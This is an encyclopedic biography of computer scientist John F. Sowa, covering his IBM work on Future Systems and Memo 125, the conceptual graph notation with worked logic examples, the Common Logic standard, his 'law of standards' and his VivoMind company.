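# John F. Sowa: IBM researcher, originator of conceptual graphs and Ontolog Forum commentator

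## Education and computer design at IBM

John F. Sowa (born 1940) is an American computer scientist who worked at IBM for about thirty years. He is best known for conceptual graphs, a notation for logic in which boxes stand for concepts and circles for the relations that link them. He also posts regularly on the Ontolog Forum, an online community for people who work on ontologies. In *Revolution in AI software*, which he posted there in April 2026, he argues that language models need logic to check them. In a May 2024 message, he wrote that the software of his company, Permion, could evaluate and correct such models' output. *Future Systems of the Past* (Polovina, 2024) quotes that message and replies to it.

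That argument comes from knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with writing facts and rules in a form a program can reason with. Much of the field relies on first-order logic, the standard formal logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", applied to individual things and the relations among them. "Every patient has some doctor" is a first-order statement. An ontology, in computing, is an explicit list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations that can hold among them. A hospital's ontology might have patients, doctors and drugs, and a relation of prescribing. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which people use to answer questions and to write. Sowa came to these subjects from a job designing computers.

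### Mathematics, and thirty years at IBM

In *Responses to Five Questions on Signs and Meaning*, Sowa (2009) traced his interest in science to his father, who had studied chemical engineering, and his interest in language to a grandmother who spoke only Polish at home. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at MIT in 1962 and a master's in applied mathematics at Harvard in 1966, while also studying languages and philosophy. He joined IBM's applied mathematics group in 1962 and received his doctorate in 1999.

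He also taught at the IBM Systems Research Institute, at Binghamton, Polytechnic and Stanford universities, and at summer institutes of the Linguistic Society of America and the Université du Québec à Montréal.

Sowa retired from IBM in about 1992, and probably not earlier. In his short biography, *John F. Sowa*, he writes only that he took early retirement after thirty years there, and Ontolog Forum's *John Sowa* gives the same round figure. Thirty years from 1962 lead to 1992, and in that year's *Conceptual Graphs as a Universal Knowledge Representation*, Sowa (1992) gave his address as IBM Systems Research in Thornwood, New York. A more exact date would be a guess, because journals often print an author's address months after the author supplied it.

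### Advanced Future Systems

At the end of the 1960s IBM's main business was System/360, a family of compatible mainframes announced in 1964. System/370, a fairly modest successor, followed in June 1970. According to Smotherman's *IBM Future System (FS)*, the company wanted something bolder because a recession had stopped the growth of its mainframe revenue and its technical planners expected the prices of memory and disks to fall dramatically within ten years. If circuits became very cheap, IBM would have to give customers a reason to buy many more of them, so it decided to use more hardware to make programs easier to write.

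The plan rested mainly on two ideas. The first was the single-level store, in which a program uses the same kind of address for all data, whether in memory or on disk, and the system moves the data automatically. Programmers therefore don't have to write code to open files, read them in and save them again. The second was a machine whose basic instructions worked directly on the lists, tables and records of programming languages, with a descriptor attached to each piece of data to specify its type and size.

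Sowa began working on the project before it took its final form. In 1969 Carl Conti, a manager at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, formed a department of about half a dozen people and named it Advanced Future Systems (AFS). Sowa (2016), in *Advanced Future Systems*, recalls that the group presented its design over a full day in June 1970. He explained the system control, and his colleagues covered the storage hierarchy, the programming language and the circuitry. A five-day workshop on Cape Cod followed a week later.

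The group's rule was that everything is an object, from a single bit to a network of computers. Each object consisted of a resource, such as a disk drive, and an "access machine" that controlled every request to that resource. Since other parts of the system dealt only with the access machine, an engineer could replace the resource with any hardware or software that gave the same responses to the same requests. In principle, this also accommodated customers' old equipment, because a System/370 could itself become an object inside the new system.

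John Cocke, the IBM designer who pioneered the simple, fast processors now known as RISC, advised the group. In *Computer Systems*, Sowa (2016) says Cocke persuaded them that a conventional computer with descriptors and a good compiler could run the whole design. Sowa wrote both of these pages some forty-five years after the events and belonged to the group whose plan lost, so his accounts warrant some caution.

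In 1971, a task force under John Opel, a senior IBM executive and former salesman, chose a proposal by George Radin instead, and the Future Systems project started that September. Sowa writes that Conti had shown the task force his simpler solution but ranked too low to prevail. The reorganization gave control to a man who insisted on building the data structures of PL/I, an IBM programming language, into the hardware.

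### Memo 125

Three years later, Sowa put his objections in writing in *Analysis of Selected Aspects of GRAD* (Sowa 1974), using the project's internal code name. The document, dated 27 November 1974 and usually called Memo 125, circulated widely within IBM.

His central distinction was between primary and secondary architecture. The primary architecture of an operating system is the small set of conventions on which every other program depends, such as the layout of the records that programs use to describe data to one another. Sowa counted seven areas of it, and held that they depend on each other too closely for separate departments to design them, even on different floors of one building. The secondary architecture is an open-ended set of programs such as editors, compilers and query tools. Once the primary conventions are firm, teams on opposite sides of the world can work on it with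 little contact. His example was System/360, for which IBM had fixed the format of compiled programs before announcing the machines, so a compiler written in England or California could produce output that a linking program written in Poughkeepsie would accept.

Sowa thought the new operating system had plenty of secondary components but no primary architecture under them. The designers of each component had made their own assumptions about what lay beneath it, and these usually conflicted. He wanted IBM to move most of the staff to interim products, put ten of its best designers in one place to settle the primary architecture, and then build up the system from a simple working version, one feature at a time. He cited the experience of Fred Brooks, who had run the development of System/360's operating system and regretted letting 150 people design its architecture when he could have used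 12.

Part of the argument for growth was that the possible interactions among components increase as the factorial of their number, while the schedulers extrapolated linearly from lines of code. The factorial looks like an overstatement, because the count rises only with the square of the number if components interact only in pairs. Either way, linear extrapolation makes the schedule estimate too low.

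He applied the same preference to microcode, the built-in programs that carry out a processor's instructions. Microcode can make a frequent operation much faster, but it is specific to one machine model. IBM planned to write the full set of system operations separately for each of three models. Sowa proposed writing them once in ordinary instructions, getting them working, and then moving only the most heavily used into microcode. He cited the rule of thumb that 20% of the operations take 80% of the execution time. By that rule, moving the other 80% into microcode could save at most 20% of that time.

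The most concrete passage is about a function that computes factorials. Someone writes it in PL/I under the name FACTORL and declares that it takes a binary whole number. Someone else calls FACTORL(5) in a separately compiled program and expects 120. But PL/I treats a plain 5 as a decimal number, which the machine stores as a different pattern of bits. The function reads that pattern as binary, gets a different number, and loops until the arithmetic overflows. Neither compiler can catch the mistake, because each processes only one of the programs. The linking program processes both when it joins them, but it doesn't compare them.

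Sowa's remedy was to have each compiler record its assumptions. For every function that other programs may call, the compiler would issue a Symbol Description Record listing the input types the function requires. For every call to an outside function, it would issue a Symbol Assumption Record listing the types being sent. The linking program would then compare the two records once, before anything ran. In this case it would find a decimal number in one record and a binary number in the other, so it would not join the programs and would report which program's assumption was wrong. Some systems of the time, such as the language APL, made this kind of check while a program ran, which slowed the program down and produced a message that reported bad data without tracing it to the caller's mistake.

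Sowa thought that System/370 could have this link-time check with modest changes to its compilers and linking programs, though the new system had no such scheme. The check would also have made some other machinery unnecessary. The designers of the command language had rejected ordinary function calls as a command format, partly because nothing would check that a user had typed the parameters correctly. Sowa replied that "the proliferation of special cases has to stop" and that the link-time check would cover commands along with everything else.

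Sowa's best-known objection appears in a note he added when he put the memo on his website. At a presentation in 1973, an engineer showed the design of the largest planned machine, which had sixteen circuit boards, each holding as much circuitry as a complete System/370 Model 168. The machine was expected to run about three times as fast as a Model 168. Sowa asked why IBM didn't just build sixteen 168s, and the engineer glared at him. By those figures, the new machine would have delivered less than a fifth of the Model 168's speed per unit of circuitry. The comparison is a fair measure of waste, but sixteen separate machines would have done very little for a customer running IBM's main database program. In the memo, Sowa had complained that this program ran no faster on two processors than on one.

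### The cancellation

IBM ended the project in February 1975, less than three months after the memo. Sowa writes that the memo "probably hastened the decision" by getting people to talk, but was not the primary reason. In his account, the major reason was that the largest machine ran many times faster when imitating a System/370 than in its own native mode.

In Smotherman's account, the schedule had slipped several times by the fall of 1974, System/370 was selling well, and memory and disk prices had not fallen as far as the planners had predicted. Bob Evans, the executive whose division built the large machines, decided to extend System/370. Smotherman does not attribute the decision to the memo or to the speed of the native mode.

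A third account supports Sowa on performance. In *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 14*, Booch recorded the memories of Humphrey, who had led an early feasibility study of the idea and then ran IBM's Endicott laboratory. Humphrey recalled estimates that programs in COBOL, the standard business language, would run quite a bit slower than on the old System/360. He said the marketing side "blew up", the dispute went up the hierarchy, and IBM killed the project. He was not much involved by then, and his dates are imprecise, but he had no stake in Sowa's memo. The accounts are largely consistent, since a slow machine would have been harder to defend while its predecessor sold well and the cheap memory that was supposed to justify it had not arrived.

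Outside evidence also supports Sowa's account that most people feared to ask "career-killing questions" in public. Smotherman quotes a former top executive, from a 1993 book on IBM by Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris, who remembered that criticism first became politically dangerous during the project. The project's cost is less certain, with Smotherman reporting a reputed figure of more than $1 billion and Sowa (2006), in a mailing-list message, calling it a multi-billion-dollar disaster. Sowa blamed the top manager for killing every competing project, and advised research funders to spread their money over many independent projects.

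Sowa has also said that he and many others saw the failure coming in 1971, though there is only his word for this. His memo of November 1974 is better evidence because it records a forecast made at the time. In it, he predicted that no customer who bought a fast System/370 in 1977 would move in 1980 to an incompatible machine with half the speed. He recommended rebuilding a design like the Model 168 in newer circuitry. IBM did so after the cancellation and announced the result in 1977 as the 3033.

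His larger claim, that IBM could have had the good parts of Future Systems years earlier on ordinary hardware, is harder to settle. The single-level store survived in the System/38, a smaller machine that IBM announced in 1978. Its successor, the AS/400, moved in 1994 to processors descended from Cocke's work, and by Sowa's account the move required one extra bit for every 64-bit word, to mark protected descriptors. This is good evidence that the design never needed unusual hardware, but it doesn't show that the compilers and memory of 1971 could have run it fast enough for customers.

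### From architecture to AI

Sowa says he switched his research goals from computer architecture to artificial intelligence during this period, after deciding that what remained of Future Systems was a development project with no research left in it. He began to design a system for implementing interactive languages, and he worked on a way for people to query databases, which led to his first paper on conceptual graphs in 1976. Frustration was probably not his only reason for the switch. In 1974 he had already published a computer study of early Greek oral poetry with his wife, the philologist Cora Angier Sowa, and he later wrote that AI let him combine all his interests while staying useful to the company.

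The factorial example suggests that the break was smaller than it sounds. Sowa complained there that programs relied on assumptions about each other that nobody had written in a common form. His solution was to write them down so that another program could compare them. Knowledge representation does much the same with facts about the world.

He returned to architecture near the end of his IBM career in "Extending and Formalizing the Framework for Information Systems Architecture", which he and his colleague John Zachman published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1992. Zachman had devised a table for describing a company's information systems from the viewpoints of the people involved, from the owner of the business to the builder of the software. The paper added columns to the table and restated it in conceptual graphs.

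## Conceptual graphs and the books of 1984 and 2000

Sowa drew the first conceptual graphs in 1968, before his work on Future Systems, in a term paper for Marvin Minsky's AI course at MIT. As Sowa tells it, the paper already used boxes and circles, with boxes inside boxes for the subordinate clauses of English. He modeled the graphs on Ross Quillian's semantic networks, which store the meanings of words as webs of linked nodes, and David Hays's dependency graphs, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The notation first appeared in print in July 1976, when the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* published his paper "Conceptual Graphs for a Data Base Interface".

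In that paper, Sowa wanted to let people question a database in ordinary language. Smoliar's *Review of Conceptual Structures* (1987) quotes the abstract, in which Sowa objected that questions in English are not really natural if the user has to know how the data are stored. A relational database keeps its data in tables, and the fact a user wants may be in any of them, under a column name that only the designer would guess. Sowa wanted one notation for both the user's view of the data and the system's view, with rules for converting between them.

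### A sentence as a graph

Take the sentence "John is going to Boston by bus". Its graph has four boxes and three circles. In the version of the notation that Sowa devised for typing, square brackets stand for the boxes and round brackets for the circles:

```
[Go] -
   (Agnt) -> [Person: John]
   (Dest) -> [City: Boston]
   (Inst) -> [Bus]
```

In the conceptual graph for "John is going to Boston by bus", each box has a type, such as Person or City, and may also have a name after a colon. A box with no name, such as the one for the bus, means only that there is something of that type. The circles link the event of going to its agent (John), its destination (Boston) and its instrument (the bus). The event has its own box because Sowa treats events as things to which a speaker can attach any number of details.

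The labels on the circles come from linguistics and mark distinctions that aren't visible in a sentence's grammar. "Tom built a house", "Tom liked the house" and "Tom sold the house" all have a subject, a verb and an object. But Tom is an agent when he builds or sells the house, and an experiencer when he likes it. When he builds the house, it is a result, since it didn't exist beforehand. When he sells it, the house already exists and is affected by the action.

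A fixed procedure turns any such graph into first-order logic. Give each unnamed box a variable, turn each box into a statement about one thing and each circle into a statement about the things it links, join all of these with "and", and put "there exists" in front for each variable. The bus journey becomes:

```
∃x ∃y ( Go(x) ∧ Agnt(x, John) ∧ Person(John)
        ∧ Dest(x, Boston) ∧ City(Boston) ∧ Inst(x, y) ∧ Bus(y) )
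```

In words, there is a going x, its agent is John, who is a person, its destination is Boston, which is a city, and its instrument is y, which is a bus.

Some inferences only require erasing parts of the graph. The formula joins seven conditions with "and", so if all seven hold, any selection of them holds too. Erasing the box for the bus and the circle that links it to the box for going leaves "John is going to Boston", which must be true if the original was. Erasing only the circle leaves the odd but valid conclusion that John is going to Boston and there is a bus. A program can also weaken the graph by replacing a type with a more general one, such as Bus with Vehicle.

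Every graph of this kind has an equivalent formula, so the graphs add no logical power. The usual reason for drawing them, given by Mann (1993) in *Conceptual Graphs for Natural Language Representation*, is that people find them much easier to read and write than formulas, especially for complex statements. The operations are also easier to follow when pictured as changes to a diagram.

### From a question to a query

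To see how the graphs could serve a database, suppose a bus company has one table of bookings, with each passenger's name, destination and departure time, and another of travel times to each city. A clerk asks, "When will John arrive in Boston?", but neither table has a column for arrival times.

A program first analyzes the English and builds a graph of the question, marking the box for the arrival time as the unknown. The database designer has already described each table with its own graph. In the 1976 scheme, as Smoliar explains it, a concept box corresponded roughly to a column of a table, and a whole graph expressed what the table meant. The program then joins the question graph to these table graphs wherever their boxes are compatible, so that John matches the passenger and Boston matches the destination.

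The arrival time depends on the departure time and the travel time. The designer records this dependency with an extra kind of node, called an actor, which can run a calculation or look something up in a table. The request for an arrival time passes back through the actor to the departure and travel times, which the database supplies and the actor adds. The clerk gets an answer without knowing that there are two tables or that the times had to be added.

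Joining is the method's central operation. Sowa adapted it from unification, the matching procedure that Alan Robinson invented for computer theorem proving and lectured on at IBM. He also chose his terms to agree with database theory, in which a join combines rows from two tables on a shared column, though his joins combine descriptions of data.

However, a joined graph doesn't necessarily follow from the graphs it combines. One of Mann's examples merges a graph for "Sue is eating a pie" with a graph for "A girl is eating fast" to get "Sue is eating a pie fast". The result makes sense, but the fast eater could be some other girl. Sowa's rules for joining graphs and making them more specific are meant to build sensible combinations, and they can turn true statements into a false one. Erasing and generalizing preserve truth but lose detail. A question-answering program needs both kinds of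 rule, and its designer has to keep track of which kind produced each graph.

The paper presented a method and an example rather than a finished product. Smoliar considered it a model of scientific writing but noted that its example needed only modest inference. The method required a lot of manual work, because someone had to write a graph for every table and dependency before a clerk could ask any questions.

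### The complaint about semantic networks

In the mid-1970s, semantic networks had a poor reputation among researchers who cared about logic. In "What's in a Link" (1975), William Woods complained that network designers rarely made clear what a link meant. A node with links to "telephone" and "black" might define the idea of a black telephone or assert that telephones are black, and a program that confuses the two will draw false conclusions. Drew McDermott accused programmers of fooling themselves with hopeful names in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). Calling a procedure "understand" does not make it understand anything, and McDermott suggested replacing such names with meaningless codes to see whether the program still seemed impressive.

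The early networks also could not easily express "not", "or", "if" and "every". It is easy to draw things and the links between them, which is enough to express "and" and "there is". It is much less obvious how to draw the statement that something is false, or how to show how much of a diagram "not" applies to.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and logician, had run into the same difficulty almost a century earlier. In 1882 he devised graphs that could express "A farmer owns a donkey" with a word for each thing, a word for the relation and lines joining them. He tried marking the nodes and lines with special symbols for negation and "every", but found no general way to combine them, and for the next fifteen years he worked mostly with formulas. In 1897 he found a simple solution, which was to draw an oval around part of a graph to deny whatever was inside it, and to allow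 ovals inside ovals. He called the result existential graphs.

Sowa first read about Peirce's existential graphs in 1978, in Martin Gardner's mathematical column in *Scientific American*, and immediately noticed their resemblance to his own. He had taken logic courses at Harvard, where the library held Peirce's manuscripts, but had heard nothing about Peirce from the philosophers there.

Two ovals are enough for "if". Consider "If a farmer owns a donkey, then he beats it". Peirce's graph has an outer oval with a farmer who owns a donkey, and inside that a second oval with the beating. Lines run from the farmer and the donkey into the inner oval, to show who beats what. Read from the outside in, the graph means that there is no farmer who owns a donkey and doesn't beat it:

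```
¬ ∃x ∃y ( Farmer(x) ∧ Donkey(y) ∧ Owns(x, y) ∧ ¬ Beats(x, y) )
```

To write the same thing with the usual symbol for "if", a logician has to change "a farmer" and "a donkey" into "every farmer" and "every donkey" and move them to the front. Peirce's version keeps "a farmer" and "a donkey" where they are in the English sentence.

The ovals also determine when part of a graph can be erased. If John is not going to Boston by bus, it doesn't follow that he is not going to Boston, because he may be taking the train. Erasing inside one oval is therefore invalid. Adding is valid, because if John is not going to Boston at all, he is not going there by bus. Inside two ovals, the negations cancel and erasing is valid again, so a program can check whether a deletion is valid by counting the ovals around it.

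Sowa used this scheme to rebuild the logic of conceptual graphs for his first book, replacing the ovals with boxes that contain whole graphs. He later learned that the linguist Hans Kamp, who was studying how pronouns refer back to earlier phrases, had independently arrived at nested boxes with the same structure as Peirce's ovals. Sowa takes this as evidence that the structure matters, and it is fairly good evidence, since Peirce was looking for the simplest basis for logic and wasn't trying to stay close to English. It suggests that the notation fits language well, though predicate formulas can express the same statements.

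The new foundation answers Woods well. A plain graph asserts that the things in it exist, while a definition uses a different form, taken from Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, in which the author marks one box as the thing to be defined. Readers can therefore tell whether a graph defines black telephones or claims that one exists. McDermott's complaint is harder to answer, because the translation into logic fixes the meaning of "and", "not" and "there is", but Agnt is only a label until someone writes rules describing what agents do.

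### *Conceptual Structures*

Addison-Wesley published *Conceptual Structures: Information Processing in Mind and Machine* in 1984. A footnote in the IBM paper had announced the book eight years earlier, and its subject had since widened from databases to the mind. Salveter's (1986) review describes the seven chapters in order. The first two cover the philosophical background and the psychological evidence, with anecdotes such as one about Shereshevskii, a reporter with a photographic memory whose newspaper let him go because he got lost in details and missed the general point. The third defines conceptual graphs, and the fourth covers reasoning with them. Chapters on language and on knowledge engineering, the craft of building systems that use expert knowledge, apply the theory. An appendix catalogs ready-made concepts and relations for students to use in programs.

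The last chapter, "Limits of Conceptualization", deals with what the graphs can't do. Sowa argued that discrete concepts and relations cannot adequately express some aspects of a continuous world. Earlier in the book, he had suggested that the brain uses both discrete and continuous processes, so a complete simulation of it may need both digital and analog methods. The chapter was an unusual ending for a book that promoted a notation of discrete boxes, and Sowa kept returning to the subject afterwards.

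Most early reviews were favorable. Salveter called the book excellent and beautifully written, though she wanted more detail on specific AI systems. She endorsed the advice in William Clancey's 1985 review that every researcher in AI and cognitive science should study the notation. Fox, in *Search for Cognitive Science*, would have included it among six AI books to take to a desert island, but he was less sure that it unified AI with psychology, as its preface promised. The links between programs and psychological findings seemed somewhat superficial to him, and he suspected that conceptual graphs could express bad theories of the mind as easily as good ones. This is a serious objection to the "mind" half of the subtitle, because describing a theory in a notation that can express any theory is no evidence that the theory is true.

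Smoliar, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, was much harsher. He found the scholarship impressive and thought anyone entering the field should know something about the graphs, but he recommended the 1976 paper over the book. He called the book very dull and said it mixed fact with opinion too much.

Smoliar's main objection was that Sowa had stretched a theory of database tables into a theory of knowledge in general. He found the meaning of a concept clear enough when it was a column in a table, but once concepts had to cover everything a person might know, he could no longer tell what they were or how a system would use them. He invoked a principle from Brian Smith's 1982 MIT dissertation, that an observer must be able to read the structures inside an intelligent system as statements of what the system knows, and that these structures must also cause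 the system to behave as if it knew those things. Smoliar thought Sowa had attended only to the first requirement, and wrote that "pictures do not answer questions". Sowa could draw a graph for a proposition and list the rules of inference that apply to it, but this left open how a machine should choose which rule to apply next.

He was right that this problem remained. Even Mann, who wrote his own conceptual graph software, described finding the largest possible join of two graphs as a hard combinatorial problem, though useful algorithms existed by 1993. Smoliar's guess that the 1984 book was probably not very different from the one Sowa had promised in 1976 is less convincing. By Sowa's account, he had not yet heard of existential graphs in 1976, and he was still using a different theory of meaning, borrowed from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, when he presented the graphs at a conference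 in 1979. The book's logical core must therefore be later than that, though the chapters around it may be older.

The dblp bibliography, *John F. Sowa*, lists no reply to Smoliar, but Sowa's 1992 survey bears on one of Smoliar's objections. Smoliar had complained that the actor nodes looked like a second notation with no clear relation to the original graphs. The survey presents actors as the links between the graphs and outside programs or databases, which at least makes their purpose clear.

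### Workshops and conferences

Users of conceptual graphs began holding annual workshops in 1986. Sowa wrote that the topics were as broad as AI itself, from machine translation to robotics, and that a shared notation let specialists who rarely attended each other's talks at large conferences discuss their work in depth. Mann counted dozens of systems based on conceptual graphs by 1993, including programs for document retrieval and a medical advisor.

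The first International Conference on Conceptual Structures took place in Quebec City in August 1993, and Sowa was one of the three editors of its proceedings. Later meetings also covered related subjects such as formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for deriving concepts from tables of objects and their properties. This shows that a research community adopted the notation and kept it in use. It is weaker evidence that the notation succeeded at its original task, because a count of research systems doesn't measure how many ordinary users queried a database through one.

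### Knowledge soup

By 1987, Sowa was calling the contents of a person's head "knowledge soup", because they are loosely organized, always changing and often inconsistent. He had raised this difficulty in the last chapter of his 1984 book. In standard first-order logic, a program can prove anything from a single contradiction, so a large collection of beliefs with one conflict in it is useless for deduction.

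In *Crystallizing Theories out of Knowledge Soup*, Sowa proposed storing knowledge at two levels. Most of it stays in a large, loose reservoir, where contradictions do no harm because nobody runs proofs over the whole. To solve a problem, the system searches the reservoir for relevant pieces, assembles them into a small, consistent theory, and does deduction only inside that theory. Theories built for different problems can contradict each other.

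In *Knowledge Soup*, a post to an AI mailing list, Sowa (1987) described some of the techniques he had in mind. One, from Eileen Way's dissertation on metaphor, handles sentences such as "My car is thirsty". The program finds that only animals can be thirsty and that a car is not an animal. It then looks for the closest type that covers both, "mobile entity", and creates a subtype directly below it for mobile entities that need liquid. Cars and animals both belong to this subtype, so the program can also interpret a car that drinks or guzzles. Another technique, from Norman Foo and Anand Rao, ranked beliefs as laws, facts or defaults, so that the system would try to give up the less important ones when beliefs conflicted.

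Sowa wrote that the talk was mostly a survey of other people's approaches and that the paper readers kept asking him for was still taking shape. The difficult step is the search, because a program has to recognize which pieces of a huge reservoir are relevant before reasoning about them. He later worked on this problem with software for finding analogies, and the alternation between guessing and deducing became part of his cognitive cycle.

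### The doctorate and *Knowledge Representation*

Sowa received a doctorate in computer science from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1999. His dissertation had the same title as the textbook that Brooks/Cole published, dated 2000, *Knowledge Representation: Logical, Philosophical, and Computational Foundations*.

Shapiro (2001), in a review of *Knowledge Representation*, summarized each chapter. Sowa defines the field as the use of logic and ontology to build computable models of some domain, and he begins with a chapter on each. The ontology chapter sorts the most general kinds of things into a grid of twelve categories. A thing is either physical or abstract, it either endures or unfolds in time, and it is considered on its own, in relation to something else, or as what brings other things together. For example, a physical thing considered on its own is an object if it endures and a process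 if it unfolds in time. The next chapters compare several notations by applying them to the same traffic light, then cover processes, purposes and contexts. The sixth chapter is on knowledge soup, and the seventh is on sharing knowledge between systems.

Shapiro, who had worked on semantic networks since about 1971, thought Sowa was probably the most scholarly writer on the subject. He recommended the book to experienced readers for its many interesting discussions. He thought its suitability for teaching would depend on the instructor's attitude to conceptual graphs, because the book promoted them so insistently that a teacher who disliked them would struggle to ignore them. He also found technical mistakes, including a wrong account of forward chaining, which is reasoning from known facts toward new conclusions. He noticed that Sowa gave much less attention to reasoning than to representation.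 Smoliar had said something similar fourteen years before.

Shapiro's deepest criticism was that conceptual graphs have no semantics of their own. He expected the box [Cat] to refer to some cat, but Sowa defines it as the statement that there is a cat, and the graphs get their meaning from their translation into predicate logic. Shapiro put this to Sowa in person, and Sowa agreed and let him say so in print. The criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because the translation, which had also answered Woods, gives the graphs a precise meaning. But since that meaning comes from standard logic, the graphs can hardly be a rival to it.

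The translation has to be unambiguous, but Shapiro found a case where it was not. The book's graph for "Every employee is hired by some manager on some date" has a sign for "every" in the employee's box and a sign for "exactly one" in both the manager's and date's boxes. The graph doesn't show which sign applies first. One manager may have hired everybody, or a different manager may have hired each employee, and Shapiro listed four formulas that fit the drawing equally well. The shorthand signs cause the ambiguity, because in Peirce's original system the nesting of the ovals determines the order.

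Sowa had said that his key innovation was the methods for relating the graphs to background knowledge, not the notation. These methods were meant to let a system reason as strictly as a logician or as loosely as a conversation required. Reviewers could check the notation against standard logic, but testing the methods required working software.

Sowa wrote the chapter on conceptual graphs in the *Handbook of Knowledge Representation*, published in 2008.

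## Making conceptual graphs a standard and a product

By 1993 dozens of research systems used conceptual graphs, but two systems could exchange a graph only if their programmers had agreed on how to write it. Sowa spent much of the 1990s working on a standard for writing the graphs. After leaving IBM, he also helped found a company that sold software that used them.

### From an American draft to Common Logic

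The standard began in X3T2, an American committee that wanted a common way to describe what the data in different databases mean. Around 1991 the committee gained members from a project that was designing the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a text notation for logic. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the project. As Sowa recounts in *Semantics for Interoperable Systems*, the committee began work on parallel standards for KIF and conceptual graphs. The database proposal ended with a technical report in 1995, but work on the two notations continued.

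The draft standard for conceptual graphs, NCITS.T2's *Old Version Of Conceptual Graph Standard* (1999), separates the structure of a graph from the ways of writing it. Besides the drawn and typed versions, it defines CGIF, a stricter text form for programs. To conform, a program has to read a graph in CGIF, convert it to its own internal form, and write it out again with the same meaning. This is a good test of whether the program loses information, though a program could pass it without being able to reason.

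In 2007 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) merged the two efforts in ISO/IEC 24707, Common Logic. The standard has three main dialects: CGIF, a successor to KIF called CLIF, and a third that uses the web format XML. Here is "John is going to Boston" in CGIF and then in CLIF:

```
[Go: *x] [Person: John] [City: Boston] (Agnt ?x John) (Dest ?x Boston)

(exists ((x Go))
   (and (Person John) (City Boston) (Agnt x John) (Dest x Boston)))
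```

In the CGIF version, `*x` introduces an unnamed event of going and `?x` refers back to it. In CLIF, "exists" introduces the event. Under Common Logic, both texts are true in exactly the same circumstances. A bus company that stores its rules as graphs could therefore send them to a partner whose theorem prover reads CLIF, and rely on whatever the prover deduced. Each notation also needs only one translation, into the shared logic, instead of a separate one for every other notation.

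However, the standard only fixes the meaning of the logical words. It doesn't define terms such as Agnt or City, so two hospitals can both conform to Common Logic while one counts only admitted people as patients and the other counts everyone registered with it.

Sowa designed one of the three dialects and published the 1999 draft under his own name in a conference volume. But he was not the main author of the logic that unites the dialects. Chris Menzel and Pat Hayes wrote the original specification of its semantics. Their version lets statements range over relations as well as things, as in "Bob and Sue are related in some way", which standard first-order notation can't express directly. They wanted this partly to make Common Logic compatible with the languages of the Semantic Web, Tim Berners-Lee's plan for publishing data that programs can interpret.

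In 2013 the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, used the Common Logic standard to define the meaning of part of UML, the usual diagram language for software design. Academic researchers built a toolset that passes CLIF to theorem provers. The US Department of Defense funded a more ambitious trial in 2005 and 2006, in which Sowa and others extended Common Logic so that systems with different logics could exchange knowledge through it. Sowa considers the extended language powerful enough for that job, but the funding stopped after two years and the group disbanded.

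### The law of standards

Sowa had doubts about such projects from the start. On 22 March 1991 he e-mailed the group working on KIF a "law of standards": when a major organization develops a new system as an official standard, the main result is that people adopt some simpler system instead. His first example in the message, which he reprints in *The Law of Standards*, is PL/I. IBM and its users' group meant it to be a universal programming language, but businesses settled on COBOL and scientists on Fortran. He made the same case for Pascal against Algol 68, C against Ada, and Windows against OS/2.

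Sowa's explanation is that a standards project makes people aware that they need a standard but takes years to deliver one, so those with urgent problems adopt whatever they can use sooner. He admitted that cause and effect were not entirely clear.

The obvious rival to Common Logic is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, in which every statement is a triple such as "John – lives in – Boston". OWL, a language for writing ontologies, builds on RDF. The dates fit the law fairly well. Ramanathan Guha joined Apple in 1995 and designed the forerunner of RDF there as a simple subset of logic. By 1997 he and Tim Bray had a version for the web, ten years before ISO approved Common Logic.

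Something similar happened in the Semantic Web project itself. Berners-Lee's February 2000 proposal centered on a "unifying language for classical logic". Guha and Hayes wrote a semantics for that language in 2003, but the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) did not adopt it, because the designers of the main version of OWL wanted something less expressive.

The business-software company SAP is a more recent example. Polovina, who has a background in SAP's products, discussed it in August 2026 in Sowa's (2026) Ontolog Forum thread *Ontology Summit talk by Majumdar and Sowa*. He wrote that SAP chose RDF for its knowledge graph because query standards, databases and trained developers already existed, whereas conceptual graphs would have required it to build a commercial engine from scratch. Polovina wrote the piece with Google's Gemini and warned of possible errors, but his explanation is plausible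 and close to Sowa's own. In the same thread, Sowa recalled that Klaus Tschira, a co-founder of SAP, had liked the 1976 paper and drawn on it in his designs, though Sowa's recollection is the only source for this.

RDF and OWL are a problem for Sowa's law because both are official standards of a major organization, the W3C. By the law, OWL should have lost to something simpler. Perhaps it did, since in 2011 the big search engines launched Schema.org, a large but simple vocabulary for labeling web pages. So a defender of the law can count RDF as the simple winner and OWL as the official loser, which makes the law hard to refute. There is also no sign that Guha chose triples because KIF was late.

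Sowa's one bold forecast from the law, that Linux's programming interface would replace that of Windows for all but old applications, was only partly right. Linux came to run most phones and supercomputers, but Windows kept its own interface on the desktop, the market in his original example. The weaker version of the law in *Computer Systems*, that evolutionary projects succeed more often than revolutionary ones, is easier to believe. Conceptual graphs were a fairly good candidate for a standard by that rule, because people had used them for more than twenty years before the 1999 draft.

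### VivoMind and Cyc

Sowa founded VivoMind with Arun Majumdar, his partner in the commercial work. In the forum post *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, Sowa (2026) writes that they began working together in 2000 and spent the next ten years developing ways to derive knowledge from various sources automatically, encode it in conceptual graphs and reason about it. This work included software that looked for analogies between graphs.

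An analogy here is a match between two graphs with the same pattern of relations but different concepts. For example, the graphs for "a library lends a book to a reader" and "a bank lends money to a customer" both have an agent, a thing lent and a recipient, so a program can pair the library with the bank and the reader with the customer. If another graph records that the library fines readers who return books late, the program can infer that the bank has some penalty for late payment. The inference may be wrong, so the program needs a separate step to check it. But this method can find relevant pieces in a large reservoir of knowledge, which was the unsolved part of Sowa's "knowledge soup". The program needs a fast way to match graphs, because comparing every part of every graph with every part of every other soon becomes too much work.

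The published accounts of this work come from the people who did it. The bibliography in *John F. Sowa* lists two papers from the International Conference on Conceptual Structures: one with Majumdar on analogical reasoning in 2003, and one with Majumdar and John Stewart on language understanding in 2008. Conference reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense, but they don't usually rerun a company's software on its customers' data. In August 2026 Sowa called VivoMind's methods "vastly superior" to any logic that relies only on language models, without citing a comparison.

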